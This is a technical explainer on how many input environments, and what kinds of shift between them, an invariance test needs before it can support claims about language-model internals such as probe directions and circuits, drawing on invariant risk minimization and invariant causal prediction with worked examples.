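# How many environments an invariance test on model internals needs, and how finely to divide them

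## What is tested, and what counts as an environment

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers to predict the next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent and how the layers compute with them. They usually make claims about one model, such as that a direction in its activations tracks whether it will refuse a request, or that a group of its components picks the right name to end a sentence. The evidence for such a claim typically comes from one set of inputs, and the claim may not hold on another.

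An invariance test checks whether the relation between a quantity inside a model and the model's behaviour is the same across several input distributions, called environments. How informative the result is depends on the number of environments, how much they differ, and how the researcher divided the inputs into them.

### Directions and circuits

The simplest candidate explanations concern a direction in the space of a model's activations. At a given layer, the activations for one position in the text form a vector. A probe is a simple classifier trained on such vectors to predict a label, such as whether a sentence is true. A linear probe amounts to a direction, and its prediction depends on the length of a vector's projection onto that direction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a predictive direction a feature only if changing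 the activations along it also changes the behaviour that goes with the concept. For example, a single direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing. Even then, they warn, that direction may not be the only internal representation of refusal, or the whole of it.

A circuit is a claim about parts and connections. Picture the model as a graph, with a node for each component and an edge wherever the output of one component feeds another. A circuit is a subgraph that suffices to reproduce some behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the model should answer "Mary". To score a circuit C, they disable everything outside it and measure m, the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. The score, called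 faithfulness, is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where G is the full model and ∅ is the baseline with the circuit disabled too. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the baseline. The task itself has no formal definition here; researchers make it concrete by assembling a dataset. A faithfulness score is therefore always a score on one input distribution.

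### Why there is no answer key

In one sense, the causal structure of a neural network is completely known. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the field's statistics, treats the network's computation graph as a causal graph in which every activation is a variable that an experimenter can overwrite. But no node in that graph is labelled "refusal" or "indirect object". A candidate explanation is a much smaller description of the graph, and knowing the full graph is not enough to determine which smaller description is right. Causal research often assumes a set of true underlying variables for a method to recover. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that interpretability has no true concept labels of that kind.

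Several explanations can fit a network's behaviour perfectly on the same inputs and still give different accounts of what the network is doing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). They found many subnetworks that each computed XOR without error. A single subnetwork could be read as logic gates in several consistent ways, and two different algorithms both got a perfect score on a test by intervention.

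A probe can succeed even on an untrained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights. A simple probe on its activations still predicted the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy.

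Researchers have no known correct explanation of a model's internals to check theirs against, so they need indirect evidence. Stability across inputs is a natural candidate, because explanations that agree on one set of inputs may disagree on another.

### The invariance condition

The argument for stability comes from causal statistics. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, define an environment as an experimental setting. It may be a deliberate intervention or data from changed circumstances, and the statistician need not know what changed. Suppose a target Y depends on its direct causes plus noise. A change elsewhere in the system can alter the values of those causes, but how Y depends on them stays the same. If a variable merely correlates with Y, their relationship may change, because the correlation may depend on whatever changed.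 For linear systems, Peters and colleagues prove that the full set of direct causes passes the test in every environment, provided that no environment acts on Y itself.

Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, writes the condition as

Y ⊥ E | φ(X),

which reads "Y is independent of E given φ(X)". The symbols carry over to language models as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | For a refusal direction | For a circuit |
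|---|---|---|---|
| X | the input | a prompt | a prompt |
| φ(X) | the internal quantity | the projection of the activations on the direction | the output of the circuit with the rest of the model disabled |
| Y | the behaviour or label | whether the model refuses | the output of the full model |
| E | the environment | the dataset, template or topic of the prompt | the dataset, template or topic of the prompt |

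The condition means that once the projection is known, the source of the prompt adds nothing to the prediction of refusal. Suppose everyday questions with a projection of 3 lead to refusal nine times in ten. Requests for code with the same projection should then also lead to refusal nine times in ten. If their rate is six in ten, the condition fails, even though the direction still predicts refusal in both environments. One environment may contain far more refusals than another, as long as the projection accounts for the difference. For circuits, the usual substitute for this condition is a faithfulness score that stays high in every environment.

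The proviso about Y matters when the annotators of two datasets follow different rules for what counts as toxic. The relation between any internal quantity and the label may then shift from one dataset to the other, and a sound probe will appear to fail. Splitting a single dataset into environments can cause a similar error. Peters and colleagues allow splits on any variable that is not an effect of Y. Topic and template qualify because they precede the model's answer, but response length does not. If refusals tend to be short, the short responses will contain more refusals at every value of the projection, and a good direction will look unstable.

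### An example with three variables

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example small enough to work through by hand:

- X₁ is Gaussian noise with variance e².
- Y is X₁ plus fresh Gaussian noise with variance e².
- X₂ is Y plus Gaussian noise with variance 1.

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The noise scale e differs between environments. A least-squares prediction of Y from X₁ alone has coefficient 1 for every e. The coefficient from X₂ alone is the covariance of X₂ and Y, which is 2e², divided by the variance of X₂, which is 2e² + 1. This equals e²/(e² + ½), so it varies between environments. A regression on both variables has coefficients 1/(e² + 1) on X₁ and e²/(e² + 1) on X₂, which also vary. In the literature, X₁ is called an invariant feature and X₂ an environmental one.

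Empirical risk minimization (ERM) fits one predictor to the pooled data. When e is large, X₂ is closer to Y than X₁ is, so the predictor relies mostly on X₂. It then fails where the noise is small or where something disturbs X₂.

The size of the shift between environments also matters. Arjovsky and colleagues use two training environments, with e² equal to 10 and 20, which give coefficients on X₂ of 0.952 and 0.976. This is a shallow shift. With a hundred samples from each environment, the standard error of the difference between the coefficients is about 0.026, which is more than the difference itself. If one of the two environments is replaced with one where e² is 0.1, the coefficient there is 0.167. This is a deep shift, and the instability is easy to detect with still only two environments.

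In the example, the coefficient on X₁ is constant, but the variance of Y around X₁ is e², so Y is not independent of E given X₁. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), the method of Peters and colleagues, requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution in every environment, so, as Arjovsky and colleagues note, it does not suit this case. Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. With squared error, that only requires the average of Y given the representation to be the same across environments. A researcher has to decide which of these requirements defines "the same relation", and the stricter one would rule out the right answer here.

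### Testing one explanation, or searching for one

Suppose someone measures a coefficient of 0.95 for predicting Y from X₂ where e² is 10, and claims in advance that it will hold in other environments. One new environment where e² is 0.1 refutes the claim. A single environment can refute a fixed explanation, but it has to be chosen carefully. For example, Joshi and colleagues observe that testing whether a representation of sentiment is separate from topic requires inputs in which one varies and the other does not.

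Passing an invariance test is less informative than failing one. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) notes that a hidden common cause can keep a relation steady across all the observed environments even when neither variable causes the other. Arjovsky and colleagues also point out that a prediction that uses no features is perfectly stable across environments but nearly useless.

In a search, by contrast, the researcher picks an explanation because it does well on the environments at hand. The three-variable example shows the problem. Suppose the researcher considers every weighted sum aX₁ + bX₂ and keeps those that no rescaling would improve as predictors of Y. With one environment, an ellipse of pairs (a, b) passes. With two environments that differ in e², and unlimited data, the only predictions that pass are X₁ alone and the one with both weights at zero.

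That was easy with one environmental feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that when there are many, a search over too few environments can find a representation that relies on environmental features and still satisfies the IRM condition in all of those environments. This representation also predicts better in them than the truly invariant one, so a search for low error will select it. Identification means that unlimited data from the given environments would single out the invariant features. Theorems give minimum numbers of environments for identification, and finite samples add a second limit.

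ICP searches more cautiously by testing every subset of the variables and keeping only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. If the test is valid at level α, the variables ICP keeps are all genuine with probability at least 1 − α, however few environments there are. But it may keep none. With a single environment, the empty subset passes, so ICP keeps no variables.

Researchers mostly find probes and circuits by searching. Training a probe selects one direction from infinitely many, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that, when the evidence does not single out one explanation, a larger search space makes it more likely that a spurious explanation will fit. Once researchers freeze the direction or circuit, it becomes a fixed claim that they can test in new environments. The environments used in the search do not count towards that test.

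### Two errors and four choices

An invariance test can accept an unstable explanation or reject a sound one. How often each error occurs depends on four choices: how many environments there are, how deep the shifts between them are, how finely they are divided, and whether they are pooled, meaning merged before fitting or testing.

More environments and deeper shifts give an unstable explanation more chances to fail. Dividing the same data more finely also yields more environments, but each one holds fewer examples, so the test loses power, the probability of detecting a failure of a given size. Peters and colleagues describe pooling environments as having the opposite effect. It increases sample size and power but leaves fewer distinct settings, so fewer variables can be identified. Pooling can also remove information the test needs. Arjovsky and colleagues cite MNIST, a standard set of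 handwritten digits, whose makers shuffled the writers so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes. The shuffling discarded the information about what stays stable from writer to writer. Pooling can cause a related problem for circuits. Rai and colleagues extracted single circuits from two pooled tasks, and these circuits scored well on both tasks while combining two separate mechanisms.

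No general recipe exists for making these choices. Federica Russo reached that conclusion in 2014 for invariance tests in the social sciences, and Lopez-Paz adopts it. For a language model, he proposes using the context of a question (a persona, a discipline, a framing or a language) as the natural environment. He aims to check answers rather than internals, but his proposal also applies to internals, as does his warning that the contexts of a single model are not independent sources. Comparing them can reveal an artefact of framing, but not an error that runs through the whole training corpus.

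If researchers choose environments by judgement, readers need to know how they chose. Two position papers from 2026 ask for something similar in interpretability research. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state, for each claim, the quantity it is about, the interventions that would measure it, and the rival explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. They annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allows. A common pattern was to state a finding from a single distribution as if it held more widely.

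Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to list the assumptions under which a causal claim follows, stress at least one of them, and explain what changes if it fails. None of the 30 papers in their larger audit had a dedicated section for this, but the coders worked from abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, which are a poor guide to what the body of a paper contains. A smaller audit of ten papers searched the main texts and also found no such section, although six of the ten discussed their assumptions in part. For an invariance test, the list would have to include the assumptions that the environments differ in the features a false explanation would rely on and that they do not differ in how Y arises from its causes.

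## How many environments invariant risk minimization needs

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) has the most explicit theory of how many environments it needs among methods that search for invariant features. When inputs are linear mixtures of invariant and environmental features, the number needed grows with the number of environmental features. When the mixture is non-linear, no number is enough unless the environments also cover the range of situations in which people will use the predictor. In some simple problems, two environments are enough. These results differ because they make different assumptions about what the environments change and how freely the search can choose a representation.

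### The objective and its penalized form

IRM fits two things together. A representation φ turns an input into a list of features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Write Rᵉ(w∘φ) for the average error of the pair in environment e. Arjovsky and colleagues pose the problem as

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘φ) over φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of φ has a lower error than w.

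Minimizing the sum of the errors across environments favors accuracy. The constraint means that refitting the classifier on any single environment, with the representation φ held fixed, would not reduce the error there. A representation that retains an environmental feature should violate the constraint, because the best weight on that feature differs between environments.

This is hard to solve, since every candidate φ requires a separate fit in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train networks on a penalized form:

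minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over φ.

Here φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The derivative is zero when scaling the predictions up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. The constant λ sets how heavily the method penalizes violations of this scaling condition. At λ = 0 the method is ERM, and as λ grows the solution approaches one that meets the condition exactly.

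Checking a single multiplier is as strict as checking a linear classifier with many weights, but the original constraint allows any classifier, linear or not. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that this difference can determine whether the method works.

Researchers still use IRM, including on text. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) injects misleading cues into text at strengths that vary between environments, and reports that every IRM variant it tests beats ERM. The theorems help explain when to expect such an improvement.

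### A count for linear representations

Arjovsky and colleagues prove their guarantee assuming that Y is a linear function of hidden variables Z₁ plus noise independent of Z₁. The learner sees X, a list of d numbers that mixes Z₁ linearly with other variables Z₂. Z₂ may correlate with the noise in any way, and the correlation may differ between environments. It must be possible to recover Z₁ from X by knowing the mixture.

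Suppose the learner finds a linear representation of rank r, meaning that it passes on r independent combinations of the inputs, and that one classifier is optimal on top of it in every training environment. If there are more than

d − r + d/r

environments and they are non-degenerate, the resulting predictor is invariant in every environment the model allows.

The proof supposes that the predictor is wrong and derives a contradiction. For each environment, let qₑ be the average product of the input and the prediction error. If the classifier is optimal given φ, the output of φ cannot correlate with the error, so φ must map qₑ to zero. A representation of rank r can map only d − r independent directions to zero, but the vectors qₑ from non-degenerate environments span more than d − r dimensions. No wrong predictor can therefore be optimal in every environment. The bound includes an extra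 d/r environments because the argument has to rule out every wrong predictor at once, and the wrong predictors form a d-dimensional family.

For d = 1,000, the theorem requires more than 502 environments when r is 500, more than 910 when r is 100, and more than 1,999 when r is 1. A linear probe outputs a single number, so r is 1 and it needs the most environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that degenerate sets of environments have measure zero, so degeneracy would almost never occur if the input covariances varied at random. But researchers do not draw environments with random covariances. Two random halves of a dataset, for example, follow the same distribution, so they add no diversity however many examples they contain.

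Arjovsky and colleagues call their bound pessimistic. In their experiments, two environments were often enough. They suggest that in such problems, only a representation that extracts the causal features can make the average of Y match across even two environments. They hoped to prove that each environment also removes one degree of freedom in the non-linear case, but could not.

### One more environment than environmental features

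In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski raise three objections to that bound. The bound takes the rank of φ as given, although the IRM objective doesn't fix it. It also grows with the number of observed dimensions, so images with a million pixels would need an enormous number of environments even if only a few underlying features varied. Finally, it shows how many environments are enough, but not what happens with fewer.

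Their own model is a classification problem with unlimited data from E training environments. (E stood for the environment itself in the invariance condition; from here on it is a count.)

- The label y is +1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise.
- The invariant features are Gaussian with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c², the same in every environment.
- The d_e environmental features are Gaussian with mean y·μₑ and variance σₑ², and both μₑ and σₑ² depend on the environment.
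- The learner sees a mixture of all these features from which, in principle, it could recover them.

For linear mixtures and linear representations, the theorem gives a sharp threshold. If E > d_e and the environments are non-degenerate, every useful solution that meets the IRM constraint ignores the environmental features. If E ≤ d_e and the environmental means are linearly independent, some representation that uses environmental features also meets the constraint and has lower error than the best invariant predictor. With three invariant and six environmental features, the theorem requires more than six environments, while the earlier bound requires more than nine if φ has rank three.

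The false solution is simple to construct. Take a direction p in the space of environmental features, with length 1. Given the label, the projection of the environmental features on p is Gaussian with mean y·(p·μₑ) and variance σₑ². The best weight for a classifier to put on this projection is

2(p·μₑ)/σₑ².

The direction p meets the constraint if this weight is the same in every environment, which gives one linear equation per environment. There are d_e + 1 unknowns: the d_e coordinates of p and the common value of the weight. If E ≤ d_e, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so a solution always exists. Adding environment number d_e + 1 in a non-degenerate position removes that solution.

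The false solution keeps all the invariant features and adds the projection on p. Its classifier is optimal for these features, and the projection carries information about the label, so the false solution has lower error than the invariant predictor.

The stricter condition from causal statistics, that Y is independent of the environment given φ(X), does not rule out this φ. The probability of Y given φ(X) is the same in every environment, even though φ uses an environmental feature.

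In general, the construction keeps d_e + 1 − E environmental dimensions. Of these, only p has weight in the classifier. The others are orthogonal to every observed mean, so they carry no information about the label in the training environments, and their best weight is zero in every training environment. They may become informative in a new environment, and a classifier refitted there could use them.

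A second theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues shows that when E ≤ d_e, a predictor that uses only environmental features can meet the constraint. This predictor makes fewer errors than the invariant predictor in every environment where the projection on p separates the two classes better than all the invariant features together, provided the classes are not too unbalanced.

### A worked example with two environmental features

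Let d_e = 2, let all variances equal 1, and let both labels be equally common. The first environment has mean (1, 0), so only the first environmental feature predicts the label there. The second has mean (0, 1), so only the second feature predicts it. Neither feature is stable alone, but the two means have the same projection onto the direction p = (1, 1)/√2. The table compares p across these two environments and four possible third ones.

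| Mean of the environment | Projection on p | Best weight | Accuracy of the false feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.707 | 1.414 | 76% |
| (0, 1) | 0.707 | 1.414 | 76% |
| (½, ½) | 0.707 | 1.414 | 76% |
| (3, −2) | 0.707 | 1.414 | 76% |
| (0.51, 0.5) | 0.714 | 1.428 | 76% |
| (−1, 0) | −0.707 | −1.414 | 24% |

A third environment at (½, ½) rules out no further directions. Its mean is the average of the first two, so any direction that doesn't separate those two doesn't separate it from them either. The same is true of any mean on the line through (1, 0) and (0, 1), so fifty environments on this line would rule out no more than the first two. The environment at (3, −2) is on the line, so it doesn't help either, even though it is farther from (1, 0) than the one at (−1, 0) is.

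The environment at (−1, 0) reverses the correlation of the first feature with the label. A false direction would now have to give the same projection for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and only the zero vector does. The formal condition is that no mean may be a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. The point (½, ½) does not meet this condition, because it is the sum of the first two means with weights ½ and ½. The point (−1, 0) meets it, because it is −1 times the first mean plus 0 times the second, and these weights add up to −1. A further condition on the variances has no effect when they are all equal.

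Independent shifts are therefore what counts, and the number of datasets is at most an upper limit on them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, express this with a matrix. For every pair of environments they take the difference between the two means, multiply that vector by its own transpose, and add up the results:

F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ.

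In their linear model with a continuous target, full rank of F is enough to identify the invariant features, outside a few exceptional cases. Full rank requires at least one more environment than there are environmental dimensions, which matches the threshold for classification. They add that fewer environments may be enough when the shifts have a simpler structure. If these means are the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant features.

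The smallest eigenvalue of F measures how much the environments differ in the direction where they differ least. In the example, it is 2 when the third environment is (−1, 0), 0 when it is (½, ½), and about 0.0001 when it is (0.51, 0.5). With that last choice, the three environments still identify the invariant features, but only through a difference between weights of 1.414 and 1.428. Zhou and colleagues find that the sample size needed for recovery scales with the inverse of this eigenvalue. By that scaling, the third environment at (0.51, 0.5) would need about 20,000 times as much data as the one at (−1, 0).

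Results for other methods are similar. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives two-feature examples in which two sets of features pass with two environments, but only one passes when a third environment is added. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) proves that adding heterogeneous environments can resolve cases that homogeneous ones leave undecided.

For searches over sets of observed variables, Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, says which shifts are needed. Researchers often ask only that environments be "sufficiently diverse", and Patel splits this into two requirements that can fail separately:

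- For each effect of Y, some environment must disturb a mechanism on the path from Y to that effect. Otherwise a set that includes the effect may pass.
- For each direct cause of Y, some environment must shift that cause relative to the others, and the influence of the shift on Y must not cancel out. Otherwise a set that leaves the cause out may pass.

If both hold, a set passes exactly when it contains every direct cause of Y and no effect of Y. The smallest such set contains only the direct causes. Many larger sets may also pass, because a set still passes when an irrelevant variable is added, so a researcher who finds a large set that passes cannot conclude that every variable in it matters.

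These results all concern when the invariant features can be singled out. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, 2025) instead examines how many randomly drawn domains a learner needs to predict reasonably well across a whole family of domains.

### Non-linear representations need coverage

The linear theorems work because a linear representation that ignores a feature in one region must ignore it everywhere, while a non-linear one can ignore it in some regions and use it in others. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this flexibility to build a predictor that looks invariant on nearly all the training data but fails elsewhere.

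The construction uses a ball around the environmental mean for each label in each training environment, large enough to contain almost all of the corresponding samples. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside these balls, but also outputs the environmental features outside them, where the classifier uses them as ERM would.

With 100 environmental features of variance 1, a typical sample lies about 10 units from its mean. If the balls have radius 14.1, the theorem implies that at most about four training samples in a million fall outside them. The predictor is identical to the best invariant one on all the other samples. The IRM penalty therefore comes only from the samples outside, and its bound shrinks with the square of their share. The predictor also has lower error than the invariant one on those samples, which offsets some of the penalty. Rosenfeld and colleagues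 note that telling the two predictors apart would take a number of samples exponential in the number of environmental features.

Suppose there are ten training environments and a new one whose mean lies at least 44 units from all the training means and their mirror images. Under the bound, the predictor matches ERM on more than 99.9% of the new inputs. If the new environment also reverses the correlations between environmental features and label strongly enough, and the pooled classifier was reasonably good in every training environment, the predictor is wrong about 97% of the time.

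Adding more environments does not help against this construction, because each one adds two balls and leaves the rest of the space unchanged. The only protection is to have training environments that cover the region where the predictor will be used. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM should do just as well with such coverage, so IRM would have no advantage.

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) explains that, for non-linear predictors, "sufficient and diverse" environments are ones where every combination of causal and spurious factors occurs somewhere in the training data. The paper calls this condition impractical. Twenty yes-or-no spurious factors alone have about a million combinations.

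The theorem proves that a bad predictor exists but doesn't show that training will find it. The construction also depends on environments that barely overlap. Kamath and colleagues observe that this lets the representation memorize which environment an input comes from. They cite Ahuja, Wang and others, who argue that IRM can beat ERM only when the environments overlap substantially.

Overlap between environments matters for testing as well as for training. Patel notes that where an environment has no data, nothing constrains its relation between features and target, so invariance is meaningful only over the range that the environments share. If everyday questions produce projections between 0 and 2 on a refusal direction, and requests for code produce projections between 4 and 6, a researcher cannot compare refusal rates at equal projections. A good pair of environments differs greatly in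 the features that might mislead but overlaps in the quantity being tested.

### When two environments suffice and the penalty still fails

Kamath and colleagues found that IRM can also fail for a reason other than having fewer environments than the linear threshold requires. They found this in a problem with two input bits, which is a simplified version of Colored MNIST. In that standard test, the colour of a handwritten digit is a misleading clue to its label.

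The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first bit, X₁, stands for the digit's shape and equals Y, except that it is flipped with the same probability α in every environment. The second bit, X₂, stands for the colour and also equals Y, except that it is flipped with a probability β that differs between environments. Kamath and colleagues prove that any two distinct values of β are enough for the original IRM constraint to exclude every predictor except the one that outputs the average of Y given X₁ and the trivial one that always outputs 0.

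The relaxed constraint, with a single multiplier, also extracts everything it can from two environments, but it lets more predictors through. Let a be the output when both bits are +1, and b the output when X₁ is +1 and X₂ is −1. By symmetry, consider predictors whose output changes sign when both bits do. For squared error and α = 0.1, the scaling condition works out as

a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

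Both sides are straight lines in β, so if they are equal at two values of β, they are equal at every value, and a third environment adds no constraint. The lines have equal slopes when a = b or when a + b = 1.25. The case a = b gives the outputs 0 and 0.8, which are the two truly invariant predictors. The case a + b = 1.25 gives two more solutions that both use the colour, with (a, b) equal to (0.956, 0.294) or (0.294, 0.956).

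Which of the four performs best depends on the training error. Kamath and colleagues trained on β = 0.2 and β = 0.25 and tested on β = 0.9, where colour usually indicates the wrong label. The entries are half the mean squared error.

| Method | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Relaxed IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

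The relaxed method relies on colour even more than ERM does. Adding environments with β below 0.28 does not change its choice, however many are added. It picks the right predictor only if the average β is between about 0.29 and 0.71, so colour must be a fairly weak clue on average. Here, too, added environments help only if they differ from the existing ones.

Comparing the average label at each output value across environments would expose the false predictor without any new data. The predictor outputs 0.294 whenever X₁ is +1 and X₂ is −1, but the average label for those inputs is 0.385 in the first training environment and 0.5 in the second. The scaling condition misses this because it averages over all inputs, and deviations at different outputs cancel. A researcher who compares only one slope or scale factor per environment can make the same mistake with a probe, and can avoid it by comparing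 the average label at each value of the probe's output.

The two-environment result extends beyond this example. If the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the environments depend on some parameter through an analytic function (one that a power series describes), then almost any two environments suffice for the original constraint. The proof for the relaxed constraint requires infinitely many environments. If the dependence is only continuous, even infinitely many may not suffice. Kamath and colleagues construct a family with a parameter between 0 and 1 in which seeing every environment whose parameter is below ¼ is not enough. Knowing how environments vary can therefore greatly reduce the number needed, but researchers seldom know this for prompts collected from different sources.

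Even with the right constraint and enough environments, IRM may select a poor predictor. Kamath and colleagues give a problem with two truly invariant predictors, one whose error is the same in every environment and one whose error varies. If the second has the lower error in all the training environments, IRM selects it, even though its error in the worst environment is higher than the first's.

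With finite data, the relaxed constraint can also exclude the correct predictor. In another example with the two bits, training environments at β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with α = 0.25 lead to a correct predictor. Kamath and colleagues then changed the probabilities by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling noise. Enforced exactly, the relaxed constraint left only the predictor that always outputs 0. Noise makes every relation vary slightly, so a researcher has to tolerate small differences, which can admit false predictors.

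Computation may also be a limit. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which two environments are enough to identify the invariant direction, and an exhaustive search would find it with a moderate amount of data. But no efficient algorithm can find it with that much data if a certain sparse pattern-finding problem is as hard as they assume. In separate synthetic tests, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no invariant explanation exists.

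### What carries over to activations

These theorems are about representations that an algorithm chooses using the training environments, and they mostly assume unlimited data. Training a probe is a similar search. If a model encodes both the invariant and the environmental features along directions in its activations, the linear theorem describes the risk for a linear probe. The number of environments needed then depends on the number of environmental features, which may be far smaller than the width of the layer. Studies of probes across datasets can help show how many directions vary in practice. A probe with its own hidden layers can treat different regions of activation space differently, so the coverage problem applies to it too.

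Suppose a researcher has three datasets and looks for a direction whose relation to the label is the same in all three. Under the assumptions of the linear theorem, if the activations contain three or more environmental features with independent shifts, some false direction will pass this test exactly. It will be stable across the three datasets because the search selected for stability. Checking whether the average label at each value of the projection is the same across datasets would not expose it either, because the false direction also satisfies this stricter condition. A subspace chosen for its stability has the same problem. Ordinary probe training is even more vulnerable, because it has no invariance constraint and will use any environmental feature that lowers the pooled error.

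None of this sets a minimum number of environments for testing a direction the researcher fixed in advance. The threshold of d_e + 1 environments arises because the search can adjust d_e coordinates to fit the environments it is given, and a fixed direction has no coordinates to adjust. In the worked example, one new environment at (−1, 0) is enough to refute p, however many other environmental features the model has.

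At (½, ½) or (3, −2), p would have passed. To choose a more informative environment, the researcher has to name other features that could explain the direction's success and find inputs where those features relate to the label differently than in the existing environments. For a truth probe, one such feature might be how common a statement is in the training text. Rarely stated truths and popular misconceptions would then test the probe better than ten more collections of well-known facts.

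Zhou and colleagues propose a rough diagnostic that needs only activations and labels. For each feature, they compute its correlation with the label in every environment and subtract the lowest correlation from the highest. The median of these ranges measures how diverse the environments are. If it is small, they advise looking for different environments before collecting more data from similar ones. They tested the diagnostic on three image datasets, each with a low-diversity and a high-diversity version. On Colored MNIST, the median was 0.12 in the low-diversity version and 0.45 in the high-diversity one, and IRM's accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 61% to 84%. The other two datasets showed the same pattern.

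Three pairs of settings are weak evidence, and a median can look adequate even when one important rival's correlation with the label never varies. For a fixed direction, the range of that correlation across environments is more useful, given separately for each named rival. If a rival's correlation with the label is 0.8 in every environment, the test has not separated it from the direction, no matter how many environments it used.

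## When a few environments are enough

IRM needs at least one more environment than there are environmental features because it searches over every linear mixture of features. Other methods need fewer, sometimes only two, because they choose from a shorter list of candidates, test a stricter condition, or assume more about how the environments differ.

### Invariant causal prediction, subset by subset

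ICP chooses among p measured variables and does not search for mixtures of them. For a language model, these could be the projections of the activations on p directions that the researcher listed in advance. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, the journal version of the paper that introduced ICP, set out three steps:

1. For every subset of the variables, including the empty one, test whether one linear regression of Y on that subset holds in all environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
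2. Keep the variables that appear in every subset that passes.
3. For each passing subset, compute a confidence region for the coefficients from the pooled data, and report all these regions together.

One version of the test fits the regression on all environments except one and checks its predictions on the one left out. A faster version fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the errors in each environment with those in the rest.

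Suppose X₁ is Gaussian with variance ½, and Y is X₁ plus Gaussian noise with variance ½. X₂ is cY plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, where c is ½ in the first environment and 3 in the second. X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, but only the relation between Y and X₂ changes across environments.

| Subset | Coefficients, first environment | Coefficients, second environment | Error variance, first and second | Passes |
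|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | none | none | 1 and 1 | yes |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | yes |
| X₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 and 0.1 | no |
| X₁, X₂ | 0.89, 0.22 | 0.18, 0.27 | 0.44 and 0.09 | no |

The two subsets that pass have no variable in common, so ICP returns nothing. The empty subset passes because the second environment disturbs only an effect of Y, which leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. In a third environment where X₁ has variance 2, the variance of Y would rise to 2.5, so the empty subset would fail and ICP would return X₁.

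With too few environments, ICP returns too few variables, but the probability that it includes one that isn't a true cause is still at most α. IRM has no such guarantee. ICP returns the intersection of all the subsets of variables that pass its invariance test. The set of true causes passes with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, the intersection can contain only true causes. Similar environments let more subsets pass, which can remove variables from the intersection but never add them.

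This guarantee fails if an environment acts on Y itself, as when one dataset's annotators follow a different rule. If this happens in at most V of the E environments and nobody knows which, Peters and colleagues suggest counting a subset as passing if it passes in some group of E − V environments. A researcher who suspects that one of ten datasets has this problem would test ten groups of nine. More subsets pass this weaker test, so ICP may return fewer variables.

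### Disturbing every predictor at once

ICP recovers all the direct causes, given unlimited data, if the environments disturb the right variables. Peters and colleagues prove this for linear systems with Gaussian noise, no feedback loops and no hidden variables. One environment is undisturbed, and none acts on Y. Any one of the following conditions is then enough:

- For every predictor, some environment sets that predictor alone to a constant that differs from its usual mean.
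- For every predictor, some environment changes the noise of that predictor alone. It can multiply the noise by a factor whose mean square is not 1, or add a shift that has a non-zero mean or a positive variance.
- A single environment changes the noise of all predictors at once, by random factors or random shifts. These are independent of each other and of everything else, and they have a probability density and a finite mean square. The coefficients that link the predictors may change too.

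With 50 predictors, each of the first two conditions takes 51 environments, while the third takes two.

This works because wrong coefficients leave some predictors in the prediction error with non-zero weight. The furthest downstream of these has its own noise, which enters the error only through that predictor, so changing the noise changes the distribution of the error. The researcher does not know beforehand which predictor this will be, so interventions on single predictors have to cover them all. An environment that disturbs every predictor includes that one automatically. The random factors also prevent the disturbances from cancelling, because Gaussian noise multiplied by a varying factor is no longer Gaussian, and adding independent noise cannot make it Gaussian again.

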